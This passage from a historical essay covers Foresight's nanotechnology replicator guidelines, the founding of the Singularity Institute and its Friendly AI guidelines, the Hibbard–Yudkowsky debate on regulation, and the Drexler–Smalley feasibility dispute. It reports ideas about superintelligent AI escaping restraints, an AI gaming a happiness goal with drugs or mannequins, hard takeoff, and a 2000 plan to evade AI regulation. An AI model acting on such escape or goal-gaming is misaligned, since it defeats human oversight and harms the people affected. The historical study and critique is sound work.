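| 12°C (4°C above his baseline) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | under 3 hours |
| 100°C, where water boils | about 12 days | 17 minutes |

Drexler had suggested that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it, and doubted that early nanomachines would be much more efficient than enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve. The 20-month estimate therefore depends on this assumption about efficiency, and a more efficient design would remove most of the safety margin.

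Freitas also considered replicators that would not have to eat living things. "Grey plankton" would feed on methane under the seabed, and "grey lichen" would build itself from rock using sunlight. The lichen would take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. The most dangerous case was "grey dust", which would float in the air, draw carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. The smallest machine that could survive the sun's ultraviolet rays long enough to multiply would have a radius of about 275 nanometres and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Existing instruments could detect a 1 per cent loss, which would give about three and a half hours' warning before the dust blocked all sunlight.

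Freitas's proposed defence was a planet-wide net of fibres a nanometre thick. Non-replicating nanorobots would carry it up from a million sites, with 88 kilograms launched at each, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. The sweep would finish long after the sky had gone dark. Freitas thought defenders could still win, because the dust would stop growing exponentially once it had blocked the sunlight it runs on. He also suggested that better monitors might detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final mass, which by his own formula would extend the warning to about 14 hours. In either case, defenders would need to have built nearly 90,000 tonnes of nanorobots beforehand.

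Detecting an attacker who lets replicators multiply quietly and then orders them to kill would require even more surveillance. Checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year would take 10²¹ nanorobots, which would together occupy about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power. Freitas concluded that a vigilant defender appeared able to detect the threat early in every scenario he had studied. He called for infrared satellites to look for hot spots, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that could forage for themselves. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney, who had criticised the rules of Foresight's Grand Prize, thanked him for "hard numbers" but raised several concerns.

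### Manufacturing without replicators

By 2004 Foresight had changed its position. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had just published their argument that factories of fixed molecular tools could do the work once expected of replicators, and Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines to take account of it. The Foresight Institute explained that a tool removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

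| Version | Main rule on replicators | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7, June 2000 | They must be unable to replicate in nature | Principles and design rules |
| 4, October 2004 | Manufacturing systems should not use them; any other use needs approval and controls | Three self-scoring cards |
| 6, April 2006 | Manufacturing should not need autonomous ones | Revised cards and a longer discussion of risk |

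Version 4 kept the old rule as a condition on any replicators that developers built anyway. The new rule is easier to check because an inspector only has to determine whether a machine copies itself, rather than prove that it would die in the wild. But version 4 also allowed replicators in "approved and controlled circumstances" without specifying who would give the approval.

Version 6 partly loosened the Guidelines. Jacobstein now objected mainly to *autonomous* replicators, which carry their own instructions. He thought replicators that depended on outside control might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security, including an "immune system" against hostile replicators. He also wrote that the main risks of molecular manufacturing came from what people would make with it, such as cheap and very powerful conventional weapons. The Guidelines did little to address those risks.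 Reynolds's law students had found that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons made this way, but the group never endorsed a treaty of its own.

### Scoring an imagined company

Jacobstein borrowed the scorecards from quality-control programmes in industry. Each item gets a score from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance). The cards for professionals and industry have eight items each, for a maximum score of 40, and the card for governments has eleven, for a maximum of 55.

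A hypothetical company builds fixed molecular tools for a small factory and takes safety fairly seriously. In its second year, a separate research team builds a replicator that can sustain itself on natural materials, and the company's managers approve the project. A neighbouring firm makes carbon nanotubes in a furnace, has no safety programme and has never thought about replicators. The two firms might score themselves on the industry card as follows.

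| Industry item, shortened | Company, year 1 | Company, year 2 | Nanotube firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates itself according to the risk | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Distinguishes replicators from other systems | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Manufacturing systems use no replicators | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Designs limit proliferation and leave audit trails | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Encrypts manufacturing instructions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Avoids replicators unless approved and controlled | 5 | 5 | 5 |
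| Any replicator is unable to copy itself in nature | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Any replicator is unable to evolve | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total out of 40** | **36** | **31** | **23** |

The company loses only five points for breaking the most important rule in the Guidelines. It still scores well above the nanotube firm, which cannot cause a replicator accident. Adding up the marks lets points for lesser items, such as keeping an audit trail, offset the risk of a machine that could destroy the biosphere. A scorecard with a few pass-or-fail items would have avoided this.

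The company's chemists would fill in the professional card, which covers environmental effects, product life cycles and security, among other things. Suppose they give themselves 34 out of 40. One item asks whether researchers try to settle disputes about feasibility quickly and openly, which is good scientific practice but does little to show whether a machine is safe. The company cannot fill in the government card, because it is about regulators and international arrangements. Its country might have no regulator for molecular manufacturing and score 10 out of 55 while the company keeps its 36, so the sum of the three totals would be meaningless.

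The cards could still be useful to a company. Low marks would show managers which practices to look at, and if the same people scored the same practices every year, a falling mark would be a warning. But the score is only the company's opinion of itself. Only the government card has an item for outside inspection, and no score counts as a pass. Foresight said precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage, and that it wanted companies to get into the habit of checking themselves.

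### Rothblatt's flowchart and other objections

In a 2005 lecture, Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, reduced the Guidelines to a flowchart. The first question is whether a technology replicates itself (Rothblatt, 2006, in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*). If it does not, developers may proceed so long as it is safe for workers, the public and the environment and does not threaten national security. If it does, the Guidelines forbid it unless it stays in a controlled environment and leaves a complete audit trail. A self-replicating technology that meets both conditions may go ahead only with an ethical operator.

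The rules have some obvious gaps. Everything at the end of the chart depends on the operator's ethics, and the best available evidence of those would be a high score on the operator's own card. Rothblatt also thought that Foresight could not have both minimal regulation and detailed rules matched to each risk, because rules get longer as lawyers make them more specific. The Guidelines called self-replication unnecessary and uneconomic, but nearly half of them dealt with it.

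Foresight's answer to the last point was that replicators remained physically possible, and somebody might build one out of malice even if no manufacturer had a reason to. Rothblatt's deeper complaint was that the rules addressed only harm caused by people. A tsunami had recently killed about 150,000 people, and hunger killed some 20,000 a day. If replicators could help with such disasters, banning them outdoors would also lead to deaths. She proposed an international body with exclusive rights to produce replicators. Member states would prosecute anyone who broke its monopoly and would screen customers for signs of misuse. Her plan would give somebody the authority to approve a replicator, which the Guidelines had not done, but it would also concentrate a very dangerous capability in one organisation.

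The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that a defence against hostile replicators would have to replicate too. Freitas's work gives some reason to doubt this, since his net against grey dust used only machines made in advance. But a defence that could not copy itself would have to be large enough from the start, and in version 6 Jacobstein allowed for defensive replicators under outside control.

In a more damaging criticism, James Lewis, who worked with Foresight, later pointed out that the biologists at Asilomar already had the technology they were regulating, while self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away (Lewis, 2009). Most scientists doubted it, and none of the research due in the next ten years or so needed rules on escaped replicators. He also thought that low-level controls on copying drew attention away from a harder problem, the behaviour of whatever intelligence controlled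 the machines. Foresight had always said that the long wait was an advantage because it left time for open discussion. That is a fair defence of writing the rules early, but it gave working chemists no reason to sign them.

### Who adopted the Guidelines

When the Guidelines came out, one company, James Von Ehr's Zyvex, endorsed them in Foresight's press release of June 2000. Freitas and Merkle call it the first corporate supporter, and neither their 2004 book nor the later versions of the Guidelines name a second. Zyvex had close ties to Foresight. It employed both Freitas and Merkle, and Von Ehr was a major donor to Foresight's Grand Prize. The endorsement did not require Zyvex to change anything in its laboratories, because the company had no replicators.

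Von Ehr wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to give advanced nanotechnology grants only to applicants who pledged to follow the Guidelines. That would have given Foresight power similar to the NIH's over biologists, but there is no record of any agency doing it. The Guidelines came closest to official use in Congress. In 2003 their wording helped shape a House bill amendment calling for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, but the final law left that language out. David Forrest, a Foresight researcher, brought up version 6 of the Guidelines at a Senate discussion of nanotechnology regulation in April 2006.

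Forrest also represented Foresight in the American group that advised the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on nanotechnology from 2005. Standards were a promising route for the Guidelines, since companies often follow standards that no law requires. In *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, he describes work on terminology and measurement but does not mention the Guidelines. He reports that after three years ISO had not even ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

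Jacobstein admitted in version 6 that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult." Companies selling nanomaterials had little reason to sign a document about machines they did not make, especially one that might alarm their customers. Regulators had a more immediate problem, the possible toxicity of nanoparticles. By the time *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* surveyed the field in The New Atlantis, toxicity was the only issue in nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus was forming.

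## The Singularity Institute's start in Foresight's circle, 2000 to 2003

In May 2000, a month before it published its rules for replicators, Foresight held a members' meeting called "Confronting Singularity". The novelist Vernor Vinge had coined "Singularity" for the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. Foresight's organisers disagreed with people who thought prediction useless beyond that point. In the announcement, Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), they proposed to explore what people could know about such a future and how to influence it by acting early. Two months later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old Foresight member, and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

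### The spring 2000 gathering

The meeting ran from 19 to 21 May in Palo Alto, and Foresight expected 200 people. The organisers modelled it on the 1999 gathering, where the design firm MG Taylor had replaced most lectures with group work. They had scheduled more than a hundred groups, according to Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity"* (2000). Each group received a problem and a suggested form for its answer. A volunteer called a "memetic engineer" wrote down the discussion, and a central team typed it up and passed it to later groups on related subjects. Those groups had to criticise the earlier work before extending it or turning to something new. An invitation that Grigg (2000) forwarded to a mailing list, in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, promised an action plan with dates and commitments by Sunday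 night.

Most of the topics in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) concerned nanotechnology, law, money or space, but several groups took up AI. Peter Voss, an AI developer, prepared a session on "run-away AI". He assumed that human-level AI was five to thirty years away and could redesign itself better than people could. He could not see how anyone would contain or outsmart such a system. His best suggestion was to imagine being the AI and ask what values it would rationally adopt, and whether its built-in motives would keep directing its goals.

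Josh Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, proposed a session on machine ethics. He argued that fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics would fail because a very intelligent robot would find loopholes, much as corporations hire clever people to get around tax law. He wanted machines that would want to do the right thing, but pointed out that philosophers could not agree on what ethics is.

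The philosopher Nick Bostrom was listed as memetic engineer for a session on robotics. According to the session's background notes, the human brain's computing power is somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nanotechnology should supply far more, and might also let researchers scan living brains closely enough to copy their methods. The group was to discuss whether an AI that improved itself would quickly reach superintelligence or run into diminishing returns.

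These notes show what the session leaders planned to discuss, but not what anyone concluded. Photographs on the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) show Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein, Bill Joy, the investor Steve Jurvetson and the open-source advocate Eric Raymond at the meeting. A few days later, Atkins (2000) told the same mailing list in *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference* that Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had not come. He found the meeting excellent for making contacts and finding funding, but noisy, chaotic and short of new ideas. He met very few people who wanted to speed up the Singularity, and was disappointed that Foresight seemed determined to stay with nanotechnology.

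### Betting on the forecasts

At its 1999 gathering, Foresight had also opened a small market to test its members' forecasts with money. The market used Idea Futures, which the economist Robin Hanson had invented to measure opinion on disputed scientific questions. A coupon on each claim would pay 100 if judges found the claim true and nothing if they found it false. The market showed the highest price anyone would pay for a coupon and the lowest anyone would accept.

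Suppose those prices are 52 and 55. A trader who thinks the claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true can buy at 55 and expect to gain 15. A trader who thinks the chance is 40 per cent can sell at 52 and expect to gain 12. Their trades push the price towards a level where nobody sees an easy profit, so people can read the price as a rough probability. A wide gap between the two prices means few people are willing to bet.

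The Friday evening discussion of AI in 2000 led to two new claims about uploading, which means reading the structure of a particular brain and running it on a computer. Members bet on whether the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload and whether anyone would upload a brain before 2030. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists the prices.

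| Claim | After the 1999 gathering | After the 2000 gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2010 | 15–18 | 25–30 |
| Awarded by 2015 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
| Awarded by 2020 | 60–65 | 65–75 |
| Reliable computing parts made by protein synthesis by 2015 | 81–94 | 50–60 |
| World output doubles between 2025 and 2030 | 30–38 | 25–50 |
| The first intelligence in a computer is an upload | – | 52–55 |
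| An upload happens before 2030 | – | 20–60 |

Hanson had written the claim about world output to detect a fundamental change in the economy. Output was then growing by nearly 5 per cent a year, which doubled it about every fifteen years. Doubling in five years would require growth of about 15 per cent a year.

The members were too hopeful about nanotechnology. All three Grand Prize claims turned out false, though their prices had risen between 1999 and 2000. One trader at the gathering thought an award by 2015 was nearly certain and bought every coupon on offer below 90, before others bid the prices back down. The preference for uploading also looks mistaken, since engineers have built very capable AI and nobody has uploaded a human brain. The leaders of the gathering's uploading session, including Voss, had expected AI to come first because it would be much easier.

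The market had obvious weaknesses. Only senior associates could trade, so nobody who doubted the whole subject was there to bet against it, and members added just $1,300 in 2000. A bet on 2030 ties up money for decades, and the organisers sensibly dealt with this by putting the stakes in a stock-market fund. A market like this also cannot price the danger that worried Drexler most, the end of the world, because traders who predicted it correctly could not collect their winnings.

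### How the new institute began

Yudkowsky had planned an institute before the gathering. He had taught himself instead of attending high school or college. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999), which he published in full on 1 January 2000, called for a non-profit "Singularity Institute" to pay for a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI".

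His technical paper on how to build one, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, first appeared in 1998. He finished a new version on 18 May 2000, the day before the gathering, and "rushed" it out for the occasion, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He announced it to the mailing list that day (Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). He signed the announcement as a senior associate of Foresight and promised to bring a copy if he could get it printed. The Foresight Institute published his announcement on its news site.

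The Singularity Institute followed in July. The encyclopedia article *Yudkowsky* (2005) dates the founding to 22 July, while Timelines gives 27 July and lists Sabine Stoeckel as a third founder. Atkins and Yudkowsky had met years earlier on a mailing list for Extropians, a group of technological optimists, and they incorporated the institute in Atlanta. Neither account mentions money, staff or office space from Foresight.

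Foresight may have helped the Singularity Institute get started, but did not found it. Foresight's gathering gave Yudkowsky a deadline and a likely audience, and Atkins went partly to meet people and look for funding. Atkins's disappointment may also have given him a reason to start a separate organization, since Foresight would not take up AI itself. But nobody recorded whether he and Yudkowsky decided anything in Palo Alto, or whether they found a donor there.

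There is better evidence that Foresight helped the institute after its founding. *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) lists Yudkowsky as speaking for the new institute at the autumn gathering on 10 September. The same afternoon's programme included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and later an important donor to the institute. In April 2001 Foresight's site published Yudkowsky's notice that donations to the institute were now tax-deductible (Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*), with a reminder about a Singularity discussion group at that weekend's gathering. Yudkowsky spoke to the senior associates again in 2003. Regular access to wealthy technologists was valuable for an organisation with few supporters.

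### Friendly AI and its guidelines

The institute's first major work was about safety, which had barely figured in the January plan. McCullagh (2001) reported in *Making HAL Your Pal* that Yudkowsky had spent eight months on it by April 2001, so he must have begun at about the time of the founding or just after. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and act to benefit people without harming them, however far they advance beyond human ability. The book opens with an endorsement from Drexler, then Foresight's chairman, who credited the institute with starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in what people could foresee of their future. Drexler strongly praised the choice of subject but did not say that the design would work.

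Yudkowsky rejected Voss's method of imagining oneself in the AI's position. He argued that humans compete, resent and retaliate because those traits helped their ancestors, and that an AI without such ancestors would have none of them unless its programmers put them there. He expected it to lack human kindness for the same reason. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers. He argued that everybody recognises this as unfriendly because people have complicated mental machinery for making such judgements. He wanted to build an AI that understood that machinery, so that it could act well even where its programmers had made mistakes.

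The institute published its Guidelines on Friendly AI on 14 June 2001, exactly a year after Foresight published its rules for nanotechnology. The guidelines contained practical recommendations, and *Creating Friendly AI* supplied the background. A later encyclopedia article, *Yudkowsky*, calls them "analogous to" Foresight's, but neither organisation appears to have said that it modelled one document on the other. Yudkowsky surely knew of Foresight's rules, since he was a member when Foresight discussed and released them.

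| | Foresight's Guidelines, version 3.7 | The institute's Guidelines and *Creating Friendly AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Feared machine | A replicator that can copy itself in nature | An AI that improves itself and has harmful goals |
| Main safeguard | Dependence on the owner for instructions or materials | Goals that stay benevolent after the AI no longer depends on anyone |
| Change in the machine | Prevent evolution and mutation | Expect the AI to rewrite its own code and correct its goals |
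| Who judges safety | Developers, with inspections later | Programmers, and eventually the AI itself |
| Compliance | Voluntary at first, encouraged through patents, markets and insurance | Voluntary, for researchers who want to cooperate |
| Government | Hoped that later versions could become law | Expected regulation by Congress to be unworkable |

The main difference is in the safeguards. Foresight's drafters wanted a machine that could not function away from its owner, such as a replicator that stops when it loses a radio signal. Yudkowsky thought this kind of restraint might work on an AI for a while but would fail "utterly in the long term," because a superintelligent system would find a way around it. He made the comparison nearly explicit in April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice on Foresight's site inviting comments on a draft. He noted that many people equated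 an AI's independence from humans with disaster, and claimed that his design would survive such independence.

Yudkowsky's approach is more ambitious and much harder to check. An inspector can switch off a transmitter and see whether the replicators stop. Nobody in 2001 had a comparable test for whether an AI's goals would stay benevolent through a thousand rewrites of its own code. The two documents also shared a weakness in that neither group had anything to apply its rules to. The Singularity Institute had not written any code, and Yudkowsky complained in an email to the journalist Declan McCullagh that people got angry about it, writing, "We *say* we don't have any code" (McCullagh and Yudkowsky (2001), in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*).

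### Which technology should come first

In *The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, Yudkowsky argued that AI had to come before nanotechnology. He thought AI was the best route to the Singularity and nanotechnology was the most likely cause of human extinction. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to prevent a nanotechnological war, but that nanotechnology could not protect against the dangers of AI. He therefore wanted a seed AI by 2010, and by 2005 if possible.

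Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more careful version of the argument. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. A society that develops nanotechnology first must survive both technologies, while one that develops superintelligence first may face only the danger from superintelligence itself, because the superintelligence could help with the rest. Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible.

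To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology on its own and a 50 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and that a friendly superintelligence would entirely remove the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of surviving both is then 50 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5) if nanotechnology comes first.

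This assumes that the odds of surviving superintelligence are the same whenever it arrives. If researchers used the extra years to make AI safer and raised those odds from 50 to 65 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would give overall odds of 0.8 × 0.65, or 52 per cent, and become the better order. The two orders break even at 62.5 per cent. Hurrying to build superintelligence is therefore right only if waiting does little to improve AI safety, and Bostrom's "with great care" and "as soon as possible" can conflict.

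Yudkowsky had reason to think that waiting for nanotechnology would make matters worse, because molecular manufacturing would produce enormously powerful computers. Building a Friendly AI requires understanding, but an ignorant programmer with enough computing power might produce an unfriendly one by brute force. More powerful hardware would therefore help careless projects more than careful ones. *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's summary of the book for the Alignment Forum, also highlights this point. If nanotechnology cut the odds of surviving superintelligence from 50 to 40 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would leave only a 32 per cent chance of surviving both. But ordinary chips also get faster every year, so the same argument favours building AI early even if nobody ever builds an assembler.

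The argument also depends on the AI becoming powerful suddenly. Drexler had expected AI to speed up the design of assemblers long before it could out-think whole societies. An AI that was only a brilliant engineer could bring nanotechnological weapons sooner without being able to police them, and humanity would then face both dangers at once. A superintelligence that could police them would need to watch and control what people everywhere did with matter. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* mentions one such vision, in which an AI acts as the operating system for a whole solar system. Joy objected that Drexler's active shields looked too dangerous to deploy, and his objection applies even more strongly to an AI with that much control.

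The urgency came mostly from the belief that nanotechnology was close, which was wrong. Nobody had built an assembler by 2010, or by December 2026. If the institute had succeeded on schedule, it would have taken the risk of creating a superintelligence many years early, with little idea of the odds, to escape a danger that had not appeared. In January 2000 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next," and according to Timelines he realized only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The case for hurrying was much weaker once he accepted that.

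### Hibbard on politics

Unlike Foresight, which tried to persuade governments, the Singularity Institute mostly hoped they would stay away. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wanted to oppose regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and he was prepared to move the project to Australia or even China.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the Singularity would change who held power, and that people who already held power would try to protect their position. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations, which would give them the goal of profit, and governments, which would give them the goal of political and military power. He thought the institute's recommendations would not stop these owners, because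 crucial words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" were not rigorously defined, so owners could interpret them to suit themselves. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to bring about regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

The next day, Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the danger was that someone who believed AIs simply do as they are told might destroy the world by mistake. Few people, he argued, want to destroy it. Anyone fighting over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide," because the AI would not do what the winner intended. He thought that anyone who understood enough to build a Friendly AI would also be able to make it represent the whole species, and would not use it for something "small and mean".

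Yudkowsky conceded more about the limits of guidelines than Foresight's drafters ever had. He said that the theory was incomplete, and that no rules he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them unaided. He also saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on somebody who opposed it. This is a candid answer to the complaint about vague terms, but it does not answer Hibbard's main point. Yudkowsky gave no evidence that technically skilled people tend to have good intentions, and some highly skilled people have built weapons for bad governments.

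Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard (2003), in a later message with the same title, offered a draft. Any learning machine above a set speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to have human happiness as its only initial goal. This limit was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer Hibbard gave as an example of where machine intelligence would probably first appear. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. A strict version would allow only a government project to exceed the limit, while a looser one would license private projects and put inspectors in their design teams. Powerful chips would contain circuits that stopped them working if someone linked too many together without a certificate, and treaties would extend the system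 abroad.

Yudkowsky objected, in a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day, that an AI could satisfy the goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" wearing happy expressions. The rule would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. This is a serious objection to Hibbard's rule, and it shows how hard the technical problem was. It does not apply to the licences, inspectors and chip controls, which a government could use whatever goal it required. Yudkowsky answered those proposals by arguing that legislators could not be trusted with the subject. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote, and Congress was dangerous because it could not tell how little it knew.

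In a message that Hibbard answered on 26 May, Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, said he thought the disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which one program improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up or step in. Almost everything then depends on whether its programmers were competent. In a "soft takeoff", AI improves gradually, many organisations have it, and there is time for elections, laws and lawsuits. Hibbard has so far been right about who would build the most powerful systems, which now come from large companies with enormous computing facilities.

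In 2004 the institute replaced its theory of Friendly AI with one called Collective Volition, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more. Hibbard agreed that the new theory got rid of the undefined words, but complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that it still discounted politics before the Singularity.

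## The dispute over feasibility and the 2003 US nanotechnology law

In 2001 Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, began to argue publicly that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Foresight's safety rules meant little to anyone who agreed with him. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms, and had campaigned for a large national nanotechnology research programme. His argument with Drexler ran until December 2003, and in its last year Foresight asked Congress to have independent experts examine whether molecular manufacturing was feasible.

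### A programme with a borrowed name

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous but did not coin it. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi used it in 1974 for machining to a tolerance of a micrometre or less, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2000 the US government adopted the word for its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies.

Barbara Karn of the Environmental Protection Agency summarised the NNI's definition of nanotechnology at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The definition covers materials with at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres, materials whose properties change because of their size, and the ability to build new structures from clusters of atoms and molecules. It was broad enough to include sunscreen particles, computer chips and drug delivery, and most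 of the NNI's money went to work of this kind.

The NNI won political support partly with a vision close to Drexler's, though it mainly funded materials and devices. Its plan referred to the ability "to create large structures with fundamentally new molecular organization", and the White House website mentioned assembling parts atom by atom. Karn described the ultimate goal as being able to assemble essentially anything from scratch. By 2003 Drexler had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

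### Fear of a public backlash

Using Drexler's word also linked the programme to his warnings. Bill Joy had brought grey goo to a wide audience in 2000, and in November 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller in which swarms of intelligent nanorobots reproduce, evolve and hunt people. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, wanted a moratorium covering carbon nanotubes as well as assemblers, so even scientists with no interest in replicators had reason to worry.

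When the House Committee on Science revised its nanotechnology bill in spring 2003, members held a "spirited debate" about grey goo, according to *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). Two Democrats, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, wanted 5 per cent of the research money set aside for studying social and ethical effects.

Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre for environmental nanotechnology at Smalley's university, explained the fear in her April testimony, published in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). She said that new technologies start with a high "wow index", which can turn quickly to "yuck", as it had for genetically modified food. She blamed that industry's failure to produce and share safety data. She saw the same weakness in nanotechnology, guessing that less than 1 per cent of the field's funding of nearly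 a billion dollars a year went to studying its social, ethical and environmental effects. She thought talk of invisible nanorobots distracted people from finding out whether nanoparticles were toxic.

Colvin was right about the immediate priority, because people were already putting nanoparticles on their skin. But her argument was no reason to think Drexler's machines were impossible. Smalley claimed they were, and he had a clear interest in calming the public. He had called Drexler's warnings a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from nanotechnology.

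### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001, beginning with speed. One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to build a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. Useful production would therefore require assemblers that copied themselves. An assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in a second. Doubling every second, there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers after a minute, enough to make the mole in half a millisecond.

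Drexler and seven colleagues replied later that year that Smalley had overstated the speed by a factor of a thousand. *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, assumed about a million operations a second, and machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. At the slower rate, a machine would take 1,000 seconds to copy itself, as Drexler had estimated in 1986, and the same sixty doublings would take nearly 17 hours.

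Smalley's main objections were that an assembler could not adequately control the atoms in a reaction. In a chemical reaction, the position of each atom affects all its neighbours, and he thought five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site mattered. An assembler would have to hold each one with a separate manipulator. The manipulators must be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to all fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a manipulator may not come off at the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible.

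In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, and the bonds within each molecule would hold its other atoms in place. Many reactions need only two partners, so a builder could fix one to a surface and bring the other to it with a single tool. The ribosome builds proteins to order without fat or sticky fingers, which shows that neither problem is fundamental to molecular construction. There was also some direct evidence from 2000, when Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

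The letter became part of an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The most specific answer on stickiness was in the caption to an illustration that Drexler supplied. In his design, a tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and pushes it into a strained part of the workpiece, where it attaches. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half. The carbon stays behind because it is now bonded more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. This method can avoid stickiness wherever such a difference in bonding is available.

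Drexler won this part of the argument. Smalley had claimed that the problems were unavoidable, so a single counterexample, the ribosome, was enough to refute him. Still, Foresight had encouraged the misunderstanding. In the same month as Drexler's open letter, Peterson described advanced nanotechnology to Congress as "broad control at the level of individual atoms".

### Enzymes, water and the missing list of reactions

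In his reply, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked where an assembler would get one, whether it would have a living cell inside it, and how it would detect and replace damaged enzymes. He also wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water attacks. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. Smalley concluded that an assembler either worked in water and had the limits of living things, or worked without it and required a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

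Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. He had mentioned enzymes to show that molecules can position other molecules, and Smalley had taken him to mean that assemblers would use them. In what Drexler called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and mechanical arms replace the random motion of molecules in a liquid. Chemical groups next to the reaction site, built into the tool, would reproduce some of the effects of a solvent or catalyst. Holding two molecules in the right orientation would make them collide more than a trillion times a second. If each step lasted a millionth of a second, they would have about a million chances to react.

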